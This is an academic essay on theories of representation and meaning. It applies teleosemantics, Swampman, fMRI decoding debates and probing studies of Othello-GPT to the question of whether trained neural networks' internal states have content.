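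Training by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Take the weight that connects the classifier's unit to the output "dog", and suppose the network ends by turning its scores into probabilities. For one picture, the usual rule is

change in weight = η × a × (t − p)

where η is a small step size, a is the unit's activation, p is the probability the network gave to "dog", and t is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 if it isn't. With η = 0.1 and a = 2, a dog that got a probability of 0.3 raises the weight by 0.1 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A sheep that got 0.6 lowers it by 0.12. If the unit is inactive, the weight stays the same. Over many pictures, the unit gains influence over the answer "dog" if it tends to be active when the network has underestimated that answer.

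That looks very much like recruitment. The unit controls the answer because of what its activation correlated with during training, and no engineer chose the unit or knew what it indicated. In this respect, a trained classifier is more like the bird than the thermostat.

People chose the labels and the measure of error, however, so one could say that the network succeeds only by their standards. A sheepdog's trainer also chooses what to reward, yet few would conclude that the dog's learned states mean nothing to the dog. The difference is that the dog wanted food before it was trained, and nothing comparable seems to be true of the classifier, which gains nothing from a correct answer. Someone who thinks that meaning for a system requires needs of its own can therefore accept that the network learned and still deny that Dretske's account applies to it.

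Another objection is that gradient descent shapes what the unit indicates and what it controls at the same time. The unit's incoming and outgoing weights start at random values and change together, whereas the bird's visual state responded to orange wings before it controlled anything. This objection seems less serious, because each change to the outgoing weight depends on what the unit already responds to, and animals also refine their perception as they learn.

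The hardest part is saying what the unit was recruited to indicate. The training error depends on the label, so "dog" and "what the labellers called a dog" would have produced the same weights wherever the labels were correct. If most of the dogs stood on grass, the unit may have been recruited to indicate "dog on grass" instead. Gradient training seems to meet Dretske's requirement that a state gain control because of what it indicates, but it doesn't solve Buckner's problem of too many contents.

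### Meaning without awareness

If a mental state could have content only while it was conscious, a stimulus that people didn't consciously see could not affect them through its meaning. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues tested this in *Imaging unconscious semantic priming* (1998). Volunteers saw a number and pressed one key if it was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before it, a hidden number appeared for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, each shown for 71 milliseconds. In separate tests, the volunteers could not reliably say whether a hidden number had appeared or tell it from a nonsense string.

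They still responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden and visible numbers were on the same side of 5. Electrical recordings also showed that their brains had begun to prepare the hand that would have been correct for the hidden number.

The hidden number might have affected the volunteers' responses without their processing its meaning, because they had already pressed a key many times for the same numbers. The brain state could then mean "press the right-hand key", much as the classifier's unit might mean "say dog". Markus Damian (2001) found support for this explanation: hidden words had an effect only if the volunteers had practised responding to them. But Naccache and Dehaene (2001) found that hidden numbers had an effect even when the volunteers had never responded to those numbers as visible targets. A state that carries the number's size can explain that result, but a learned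 link between a numeral and a key can't.

Someone who thinks content requires consciousness might suggest that the volunteers briefly experienced the number but couldn't report it. The tests measured what they could report, which is closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness. The experiment counts against the view that a state must be conscious now to have content. Searle's connection principle, which requires only that the state could become conscious, is compatible with the result, because the volunteers would have seen the number if it had stayed on the screen a little longer.

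### Whether all meaning starts in experience

Some philosophers accept results like these but still hold that original intentionality comes only from experience, a view called the phenomenal intentionality theory. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that a creature with exactly your experiences would share much of what your thoughts are about, even if it were a brain in a vat whose experiences had quite different causes. They thought that what it is like to see a red apple already presents things as being a certain way, before we know anything about the experience's causes.

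The proponents disagree about unconscious states. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), argues that these states have derivative content. An unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to it, and the source of that content is the interpreter's own conscious states. Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), argues that an unconscious state in vision may track something in the world and play a useful role without having genuine intentionality. She argues that tracking often gives the wrong content even for conscious states. For example, an experience of blue may track a complicated way of reflecting light, but blue does not look that way to anyone.

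On Mendelovici's view, the brain state caused by the hidden number tracks the number and affects the hand, but it isn't about anything in the full sense. This is consistent with the experiment, but it means that tracking and use alone explain the 24 milliseconds. Under Kriegel's rule, an ideal interpreter might assign a content to the classifier's unit too. Kriegel could call that content derived, but it would depend on the facts about the unit that an ideal interpreter would consult, and an actual researcher's label could get those facts wrong.

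Daniel Dennett, in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), denied that anyone has original intentionality in the strong sense that Searle needs. He imagined a person who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule she sleeps in. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots. Searle would say that its aims are derived from hers, however cleverly it pursues them. But Richard Dawkins had described animals, including people, as survival machines built by natural selection to preserve their genes, and Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

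One can resist this conclusion because the sleeper has purposes to pass on to the robot, while natural selection has none. A teleosemantic theorist could say that functions produced by selection are original because no interpreter was involved. Dennett's example still makes it hard to dismiss a system's meanings simply because something else shaped the system. A trained network, like the robot, was built by engineers with purposes, but that alone doesn't show that its states have no content.

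### A network made by chance

History-based theories also have a well-known problem. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content depends on selection or learning, his states are not about anything, even when he complains about a fly.

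*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) sets out the teleosemanticists' defence with a second coincidence. A man has a heart attack, and at that moment an exact copy of him appears, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man because his heart is failing to perform its function. The copy's "heart" was not selected for anything, so there is nothing it is failing to do. Teleosemanticists argue that content requires norms of this kind, and that Swampman, lacking a history, has no such norms and therefore no content. They add that their theory is about how content arises in the real world, so intuitions about impossible coincidences carry little weight.

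By a similar accident, a fault in a computer's memory could write the exact weights of the trained dog classifier. This is extremely unlikely, since even a network with only a thousand 16-bit weights has 2^16,000 possible settings. But the accidental network would give the same activations as the trained one for every photograph. Probes would read the same information from it, and the teapot experiment would produce the same answer, "dog". On a history-based theory, the trained unit could have content while the matching unit in the accidental network had none, and no test on the two networks could detect the difference.

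An ordinary copy of the weights raises no such problem, because the copying process connects it to the original training. The accidental network is troubling because we could fully explain how it classifies photographs without mentioning any history. This is Egan's objection to Neander in another form, and teleosemantic theorists can again reply that such an explanation provides no standard of error.

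Lalor tries to keep history important while shortening how much of it is needed. He suggests that Swampman's states have no content at the instant he appears, but that they can acquire it very quickly. If his eyes follow a buzzing fly as he waves it away, the states controlling his behaviour are now about the fly. On his view, there must be a causal reason why the organism's structures persist and stay coordinated with its surroundings. Evolution and learning are the usual reasons, but Lalor thinks there could be others.

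This is harder to apply to a classifier whose weights no longer change. Processing photographs would bring the accidental network into contact with dogs but would not change anything in it. If engineers kept it running because it classified dogs well, its success would help cause its continued existence, but through the engineers' purposes, as with the thermostat. Buckner instead bases content on what a learner's states would come to track better as it corrected its prediction errors. The accidental network could then have content from the moment it began to learn, but a fixed network would have no future corrections of this kind, even if it had a long training history.

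### From meaningless outputs to internal states

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. It follows from these premises that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has no literal meaning when a chatbot produces it.

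They use ambiguous words to support the premise about intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They argue that the point extends to every word, because any string could belong to countless possible languages and something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them. They require only an implicit intention, which the speaker need not be able to state. Sita counts as having one because a thought containing her concept of the animal led her to speak.

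When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn from it. Their view is a version of Searle's claim that the meaning is borrowed.

The most effective reply rejects the premise about intentions for human speakers as well. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) consider someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The sentence is meaningful but false, because "rats" still means rats even though the speaker never intended to use the word. Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning depends on which item the speaker's mental vocabulary selected and whether that item has the right causal history in the language.

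Stone and Stojnić think that language models select words in a comparable way. In the training text, "racket" sometimes appears near "tennis" and "serve", and sometimes near "din" and "banging". The model predicts these neighbours better if it gives the two uses different internal vectors, and they cite evidence that models do separate word senses like this. If so, when a model outputs "racket", it can be the word for the sports equipment or the word for noise without any intention to communicate. They deliberately leave open whether the chatbot itself means what its sentence says.

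This account also explains Sita's mistake, since she selected the word for the animal. It brings the two sides closer, because the implicit intention Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe is also an internal state that leads to a choice of words. Much of the disagreement is then about whether a language model has internal states that distinguish the animal from the cricket bat.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it doesn't, because the characters of "bat" get the same vector whatever the word means. That is true when the word enters the model, but in later layers the vector also depends on the surrounding words, and those layers determine the output. Their argument is stronger on reference, because separating two uses of a word doesn't make either of them about animals. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained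 on its texts would learn the same weights, so the weights don't seem to determine what the words refer to.

The drinks machine was also the same inside in the United States and in Panama. Anyone who thinks history or surroundings help fix content would expect that identical weights could carry different contents. The example is a serious problem only for theories on which content depends entirely on what is inside the network. Even on those theories, the network could still have contents about text, such as which words tend to follow which, because these would be the same for both communities.

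Deciding whether the outputs have meaning therefore doesn't settle what the internal states mean. Stone and Stojnić argue that sentences have meaning because of the conventions of a public language, but no community has conventions for using a unit in the middle of a network. The answers that leave Searle's room may be meaningful Chinese sentences even if the symbols mean nothing to anything inside it. Internal states may also have meaning in a system that produces no language. A toad doesn't intend to communicate anything when it turns towards a worm, but its T5-2 cells may still represent the worm because of what makes them fire and what the toad does next.

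## What can be decoded from a brain and what the brain uses

Ewert could trace a toad's prey signal from one group of cells to the next. Most researchers who study the human brain have to work from outside the skull, where they can't follow single connections. Instead, they show people pictures, measure the activity in a brain area, and train a program called a decoder to tell from that activity which picture each person saw. If the decoder succeeds, they often report that the area represents whatever distinguishes the pictures. But the decoder is outside the brain, so its success doesn't show that any part of the brain uses the activity in the same way.

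### How researchers train a decoder

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains the method with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer lies in a scanner and looks at stripes that tilt left on some trials and right on others. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It gives one number for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue.

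With N voxels, each trial is a point in a space of N dimensions, like the activations of a layer in an artificial network. A linear classifier, the most common kind of decoder, gives each voxel a weight and computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are the voxels' activity, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The researchers use some of the trials to find weights that make s positive for left-tilting stripes and negative for right-tilting ones. They then test the classifier on the remaining trials, because it could have fitted accidental noise in the first set. They repeat this until each part of the data has served as the test, and average the results. If the average accuracy is reliably above chance, the two patterns of activity are distinguishable.

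Suppose there are only two voxels, with activity of (5.2, 4.8) for left-tilting stripes and (4.8, 5.2) for right-tilting ones. Older methods averaged the activity across an area, which gives 5 in both cases. But a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 gets 0.4 for left and −0.4 for right. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues showed the advantage of looking at patterns. They left out the fusiform face area, a small region that many researchers thought was specialised for faces, and could still distinguish faces using the activity around it.

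### The decoder's dictum

For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya 2017), Oscar Vilarroya asked 266 researchers who used the word "representation" in their papers what they meant by it. The 102 who answered generally agreed that there was no accepted theory of neural representation. He thinks most of them could accept a minimal definition of a neural representation as a pattern of activity that stands for some feature of the environment in the brain's internal workings. A decoder can show that the pattern and the feature are correlated, but not that the pattern stands for the feature in those workings.

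Ritchie and colleagues call the usual inference the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. If a decoder can distinguish two conditions, the activity carries information about the difference between them.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it from that pattern.
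3. A representation is a state that carries information about its reliable causes, in a format that allows the brain to use it.
4. Linear classifiers work in much the same way as the brain does when it decodes its own signals.
5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something from a pattern, that is good evidence that the pattern represents it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. This step is appealing because a neuron, to a first approximation, adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, so a single neuron could in principle compute something like s. Researchers avoid more powerful, non-linear classifiers because these might extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues object that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they will use almost any difference between the conditions, whether or not the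 brain uses it. Neurons may be able to compute weighted sums, but it doesn't follow that any neuron computes the particular sum that the classifier found.

The primary visual cortex (V1) is a good test because researchers already know that its cells respond to tilt. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that a typical voxel there contains about 40,000 neurons. Cells that respond most to the same tilt form clusters too small for fMRI to resolve, so each voxel should respond about equally to every tilt. Classifiers can still decode tilt from V1, and researchers disagree about why. Voxels may happen to contain slightly more cells tuned to one tilt than to another, or the layout of V1 as a whole may be biased. The classifier may also be using activity caused by the outer edges of the striped patch. Decoding gives the right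 answer about what V1 represents, but the classifier may be using something other than that representation.

Decoding can also point to the wrong area. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of the cells in V1. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Nor does a failure to decode something from an area show that the information is absent there. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI of certain areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings showed that neurons in those areas distinguished one face from another.

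Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the dictum is false, but they allow that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence agrees with it. Bayes' rule helps clarify how much. If R is the hypothesis that an area represents a feature and D is successful decoding, then observing D multiplies the odds on R by P(D | R) / P(D | not R). Suppose decoding works in 90% of areas that represent a feature and in 60% of areas that only carry information about it. The ratio is then 1.5, which changes even odds to 3 to 2. This is some evidence for R, but not strong evidence, and the ratio gets closer to 1 as the classifier gets better at picking up whatever information is available.

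### The experimenter or the cortex as receiver

De-Wit and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion about who receives the signal. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a transmitter sends a signal along a channel to a receiver, which decodes it. De-Wit and colleagues argue that brain-imaging studies tend to treat the experimenter as the receiver, when the important question is what the rest of the cortex can receive.

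They use a thermostat as an example. In one design, the heater stays on for as long as current flows through a wire. In another, each burst of current switches the heater from on to off or from off to on. An engineer who measured only the current could not tell which design she was looking at, so she wouldn't know how the current affected the heater. Similarly, a neuron may fire strongly whenever an object appears, while the next area responds only to the timing of its firing. An experimenter could then detect the object from the strength of the firing, even though the brain does not use that strength.

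De-Wit and colleagues use "potential information" for signals that an experimenter can decode, and "actual information" only for signals that another part of the brain uses. Their definition of actual information is stricter than Ryder's, which lets a state carry information that nothing uses. It is closer to what consumer-based theories of content require.

The brain's wiring is one reason to distinguish what can be decoded from what the brain uses. The next visual area, V2, receives much of V1's output, but each part of V2 receives signals from only a small region of V1. A decoder often combines voxels from the whole of V1, so there may be no part of V2 that could compute the same sum.

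V1 also contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in space. An experimenter can use the map to work out where an object is. But it isn't obvious how two V1 neurons being next to each other could affect a neuron elsewhere. De-Wit and colleagues mention a patient known as DF, whose brain damage left her maps in V1 intact but made her very poor at judging where objects are in relation to one another. An intact map therefore isn't enough for these judgements. Healthy brains may still use the map, though, because DF's damage may have affected the areas that would normally use it.

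Sometimes brain activity only needs to be informative to the experimenter. For example, a doctor who scans an unresponsive patient for signs of consciousness can use any activity that indicates consciousness, whatever that activity does in the patient's brain.

### Decoding the same mistakes

One way to find out whether a pattern matters to the brain is to examine it when people make mistakes. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher did this in 2007, using fMRI to record volunteers' brain activity as they judged which of three categories a shape belonged to. The researchers could decode the category both from early visual areas that contain maps of the visual field and from the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), a later area involved in recognising objects.

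In LOC, the category was decodable when volunteers answered correctly but not when they answered incorrectly. In the early areas, decoding accuracy did not depend in this way on whether the answer was right. De-Wit and colleagues add that when a volunteer made a mistake, the LOC decoder often made the same one, whereas the early-area decoder's errors were unrelated to the volunteers' errors. Williams and colleagues concluded in their paper's title that only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance.

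This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, because a pattern that is wrong when the person makes an error may be a cause of that error. But it could also be an effect, since LOC activity might partly reflect the answer the volunteer had already chosen. The pattern would then mean something like "say category A", as the classifier's unit might mean "say dog". De-Wit and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what area could combine signals from the whole of LOC as the decoder did. The result also doesn't show that the early patterns are useless, since LOC may depend on them after further processing.

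Ritchie and colleagues agree that a link with behaviour is not enough, and suggest testing a more specific prediction. In psychological models of decision-making, people respond faster when the evidence is far from the boundary between two answers. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that people also responded faster when their pattern of brain activity was further from the classifier's boundary. A match like this makes it more plausible that the brain uses the format the decoder found, though the evidence is still a correlation.

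De-Wit and colleagues prefer experiments that identify both the signal and its receiver. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues recorded simultaneously from V1 and a later visual area, V4, and found that signals from V1 to V4 had higher frequencies than signals from V4 to V1. When they induced high-frequency activity in V1, activity in V4 increased. This shows which aspect of V1's activity affects V4, but little about what the signals mean.

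### Why the retina is hard to read

All the brain's visual information about an object comes through the retina, so if someone can see that an animal is a cat, the signals leaving the eye must have carried enough information to identify it. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, point out that a powerful decoder could probably classify images from retinal recordings, but that this wouldn't make image classification the retina's main purpose.

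The difficulty is the format. The same cat produces very different retinal signals when it turns round or walks into the shade, and no simple weighted sum of the signals will be high for cats and low for everything else. A smaller example shows how information can be present and still be out of reach of a linear reader. Imagine two light sensors side by side, each with a value of 1 if its patch of the scene is bright and 0 if it is dark. There is an edge between the patches if exactly one of them is bright. A linear reader would need weights for which w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive only when there is an edge:

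- one patch bright: w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0
- both dark or both bright: b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding those in the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist, even though the two sensors determine whether there is an edge. If we add a cell, x₃, that is active only when both patches are bright, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ is 1 if there is an edge and 0 if there isn't. The extra cell's value depends entirely on the two sensors, so it adds no information, but it puts the information into a format that a simple reader can use.

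The visual system does something similar on a much larger scale. Its later stages cannot add information about the object that was missing from the retinal signals, but they can make the information in those signals easier to read. The toad's T5-2 cells are a simpler example, since their firing matches the toad's choice of prey and no retinal cell's firing does.

Whether the retina represents cats therefore depends on what is decoding its signal. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares the retinal signal to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for those who can decrypt it. A person's visual system can decode object identity from the retina, so in a generous sense the retina represents objects for that person, but not for a single neuron at the next stage.

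### Edge detectors that compute curvature

Researchers can know exactly what makes a cell fire without knowing what the cell is for. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex responded better to tilted bars and edges than to spots of light. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) questions the common assumption that the cells' job was to detect the boundaries of objects. Boundaries take up little of most images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The cells also respond to gradual changes in brightness, though less strongly, and those weaker responses might be useful too.

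Gradual shading can show how a surface curves. At any point, a surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. On a cylinder of radius 5 cm, the curvature is 1/5 per centimetre around the cylinder and zero along its length. On a ball of the same radius, it is 1/5 per centimetre in every direction. These values describe the shape well, but they are hard to recover from a picture because shading also depends on where the light comes from and how the surface is turned.

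Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to compute curvature from images of simple shaded surfaces. They then examined its hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. The inputs that activated these units were surprisingly similar to those that activate the cells in the visual cortex that people called edge or bar detectors, even though nobody had trained the network to find edges.

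A unit's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it. Lehky and Sejnowski introduced the term "projective field" for a unit's connections to later stages, which determine what the unit drives. In a simple layered network, a hidden unit has the activity

h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

and contributes vₖh to the input of output unit k. The w's determine its receptive field and the v's make up its projective field. Two networks could have hidden units with identical w's, one connected to an output for "edge here" and the other to an output for "strongly curved". A researcher who recorded only the hidden units' responses could not tell the two apart. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that receptive fields alone are a poor basis for working out what a neuron does, and that one also has to consider its projective field.

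In the dog classifier, the labels "dog" and "grass" describe the unit's receptive field, and "say dog" describes its projective field. The dispute over the frog has a similar structure, since Neander starts from the signal's causes and Millikan from its effects.

The network shows that the responses of cells in the visual cortex to bars and edges are compatible with the cells computing curvature, so those responses can't establish that the cells are edge detectors. It doesn't show that the cells do compute curvature, or that each hidden unit means "curvature". The units contribute to the curvature values together, and it may be impossible to say what a single unit represents without mentioning the others. But if someone showed the network an edge and decoded it from the hidden units, "represents edges" would still be a poor description of what those units do for the network.

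### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation": a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it.

Information in a neural state can be useful, usable or used without being all three. The retina carries information about object identity that is useful to an animal, but not in a format that a simple reader can use. When a rat searches a maze for food, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode from its brain state, but it won't help the rat find the food. The texture could become useful if the rat needed to climb out. Information can also be both useful and usable without affecting what the rat does.

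Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to define three levels at which researchers work:

| Level | What counts as a representation | Typical test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: information | A state that varies with something in the world | Correlation with a stimulus | Which of many correlated things it represents |
| 2: usability | A state with useful information, a usable format, or both | Linear decoding | Whether anything in the system reads it |
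| 3: use | A state that affects later processing or behaviour | Intervention | Its exact format and content |

In these terms, the decoder's dictum is an inference from Level 2 evidence to a Level 3 conclusion. The comparison between V1 and V5/MT+ shows why the difference matters. Going by decoding accuracy, V1 was the better candidate for the motion area, but an important part of the case for MT is that interventions there change a monkey's judgements of which way dots are moving.

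The levels also differ in how mistakes are understood. Some people see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose a socket produced exactly the same activity in the fusiform face area as a face does. At Level 1, the activity would represent "face or socket", which is the disjunction problem again. At Level 2, researchers can call the response to the socket an error, but they have to supply the assumption that the area's task is to identify other people. At Level 3, they look for the state that caused the mistaken behaviour, such as a hand reaching for an object that isn't there.

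Baker and colleagues stress that the later levels are not necessarily more correct. Someone who memorises a sentence in a foreign language without understanding it stores a pattern that hardly affects how they respond to the language. The pattern may become useful once they learn the language. Level 2 can describe this potential, but Level 3 would not cover it until the pattern began to have an effect. A researcher who wants to know how much information survives at some layer of a network may need only Level 1.

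This is a reasonable view of scientific practice, but the levels differ in how well they show what a state means for the system containing it. A state can pass the tests at Levels 1 and 2 even if nothing in the system uses it, so only Level 3 deals directly with the consumer. Even Level 3 requires deciding who the consumer is. Baker and colleagues allow it to be a part of the brain, the whole animal, or someone outside. For example, a baby's distress may represent its own discomfort within the baby, but a need for help within the larger system of baby and parent. They define the user as whatever process receives the representation and performs the task in question, so choosing a different task can give the same state a different content.

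As Baker and colleagues note, showing that the frog's brain uses a signal doesn't settle what the signal means either. An intervention can show that a state affects behaviour without showing which description of the state is right. More precise interventions would help, but interventions in a living brain usually affect many cells at once. In an artificial network, researchers can read and change each unit exactly, so after a probe decodes information, they can test whether the network uses it. They have done this with transformers trained to play board games and with language models.

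## Othello-GPT and the difference between "black" and "mine"

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns those discs over, which changes their colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but it never leaves the board.

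In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. A transformer is the kind of network behind GPT and other language models. It receives a list of symbols, and each layer updates the activations at every position in the list, using information from earlier positions. This network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and 512 activations at each position. It used 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The lists did not include disc colours, any statement that C4 is next to B4, or any description of a board.

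The network's only task was to predict the next symbol. Its main training set was 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network without the games that open on C5, which are about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised the games.

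### Finding a board and changing it

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the position by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of their own, which can compute more than a weighted sum, were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer.

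*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a probe that powerful might itself have worked out the board from traces of the moves. A control experiment makes this less likely. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves, and it got about a quarter of the squares wrong.

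They then chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because information from earlier positions in the list could otherwise restore the original output. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

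A probe could decode the board from the network's internal state, and changing that state changed the predicted moves accordingly. So "black", "white" and "empty" looked like good names for what the network represented.

### Whose disc is it?

Li and colleagues took the failure of the linear probes to mean that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked well if they were trained on different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared the two sets of labels at every layer of an eight-layer network:

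| Layer | Linear probe accuracy for black, white, empty | Linear probe accuracy for mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than that of a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random. After t moves there are 4 + t discs on the board, so over a whole game about 53% of squares are occupied on average. Such a probe would be right about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of the time. The linear colour probes did little better than this at any layer.

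The reason is that a disc's owner, in this sense, changes with every move even if its colour doesn't. As long as nobody misses a turn, black plays the odd-numbered moves:

| Colour of disc | Number of the next move | Player about to move | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Odd | Black | Mine |
| Black | Even | White | Yours |
| White | Odd | Black | Yours |
| White | Even | White | Mine |

Suppose the activations contain one number that is 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours", and another that is 1 before an odd move and 0 before an even one. The disc is black if the two numbers are equal and white if they differ. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two numbers can separate these cases, but a probe with an extra layer can, which would explain why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could read the colour.

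If we know the move number, the owner tells us the colour and the colour tells us the owner. Writing H for the uncertainty that remains,

H(colour | owner, move number) = H(owner | colour, move number) = 0

The two descriptions therefore carry the same information, so a theory on which a state means whatever it carries information about doesn't settle which is right. The format supports "mine", however, because a simple decoder can extract whose piece it is directly.

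Representing discs as "mine" or "yours" also suits the task, because one rule for legal moves then serves both players. Suppose three squares in a row are empty, white and black. Black can play on the empty square, but these discs don't let white play there. If the row is instead described as "empty, yours, mine", the first square is legal for whoever is about to move. With colours, later layers would need two rules and a way of choosing between them. Nanda and colleagues describe the original colour labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", because people see black and white on the board.

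However, the format doesn't show which feature the model uses. The later layers of a transformer can also compute nonlinear functions, so they could in principle recover the colour and use that instead.

### How the network uses the owner

Nanda and colleagues intervened by simple addition. If x is the list of activations at some layer and d is the probe's direction for "C4 is mine", they replaced x with

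x′ = x + αd

where α sets the strength of the change, and did the same at every layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02.

Nanda and colleagues needed only one fixed direction for each state of each square, whichever player was about to move. This is better evidence than the low error rates that "mine" is a better name than "black". A fixed direction for "C4 is black" could not work in the same way, because making the disc black means making it "mine" before an odd move and "yours" before an even one. The low error rates don't settle the question by themselves, because changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" at any given move also changes its colour, and Li and colleagues' colour probe had guided interventions almost as well.

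The way the network computes the board also supports the name "mine" over "black". Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the input, which here is a list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found heads that drew only on every second move, so some collected the moves of the player about to move and others the opponent's.

Hazineh and colleagues changed the network's representation of the board at one layer at a time. This worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no apparent effect on the predicted moves, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. They also trained a one-layer network, which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger network, but changing these representations did not affect its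 predictions in the expected way. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare such information to ripples on a pond, from which a good enough decoder could work out which block letters somebody had thrown in. "Mine" describes something the eight-layer network uses, but in the one-layer network it may describe only something a probe can find.

More recent work has found further structure in these directions. A linear probe for the whole board has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, and nothing in it connects "C4 is mine" with "C4 is empty" or "D5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that had to build all of them from one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states. It scores the claim that square s is in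 state c as

score = rₛᵀ B f_c

where B is a matrix computed from the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters as the linear one. To change a disc's owner, Lee and colleagues swapped the state vector attached to its square, and the network's predictions then had almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The network's representation of "C4 is mine" thus seems to have a part for the square and a part for its state, as the English sentence does.

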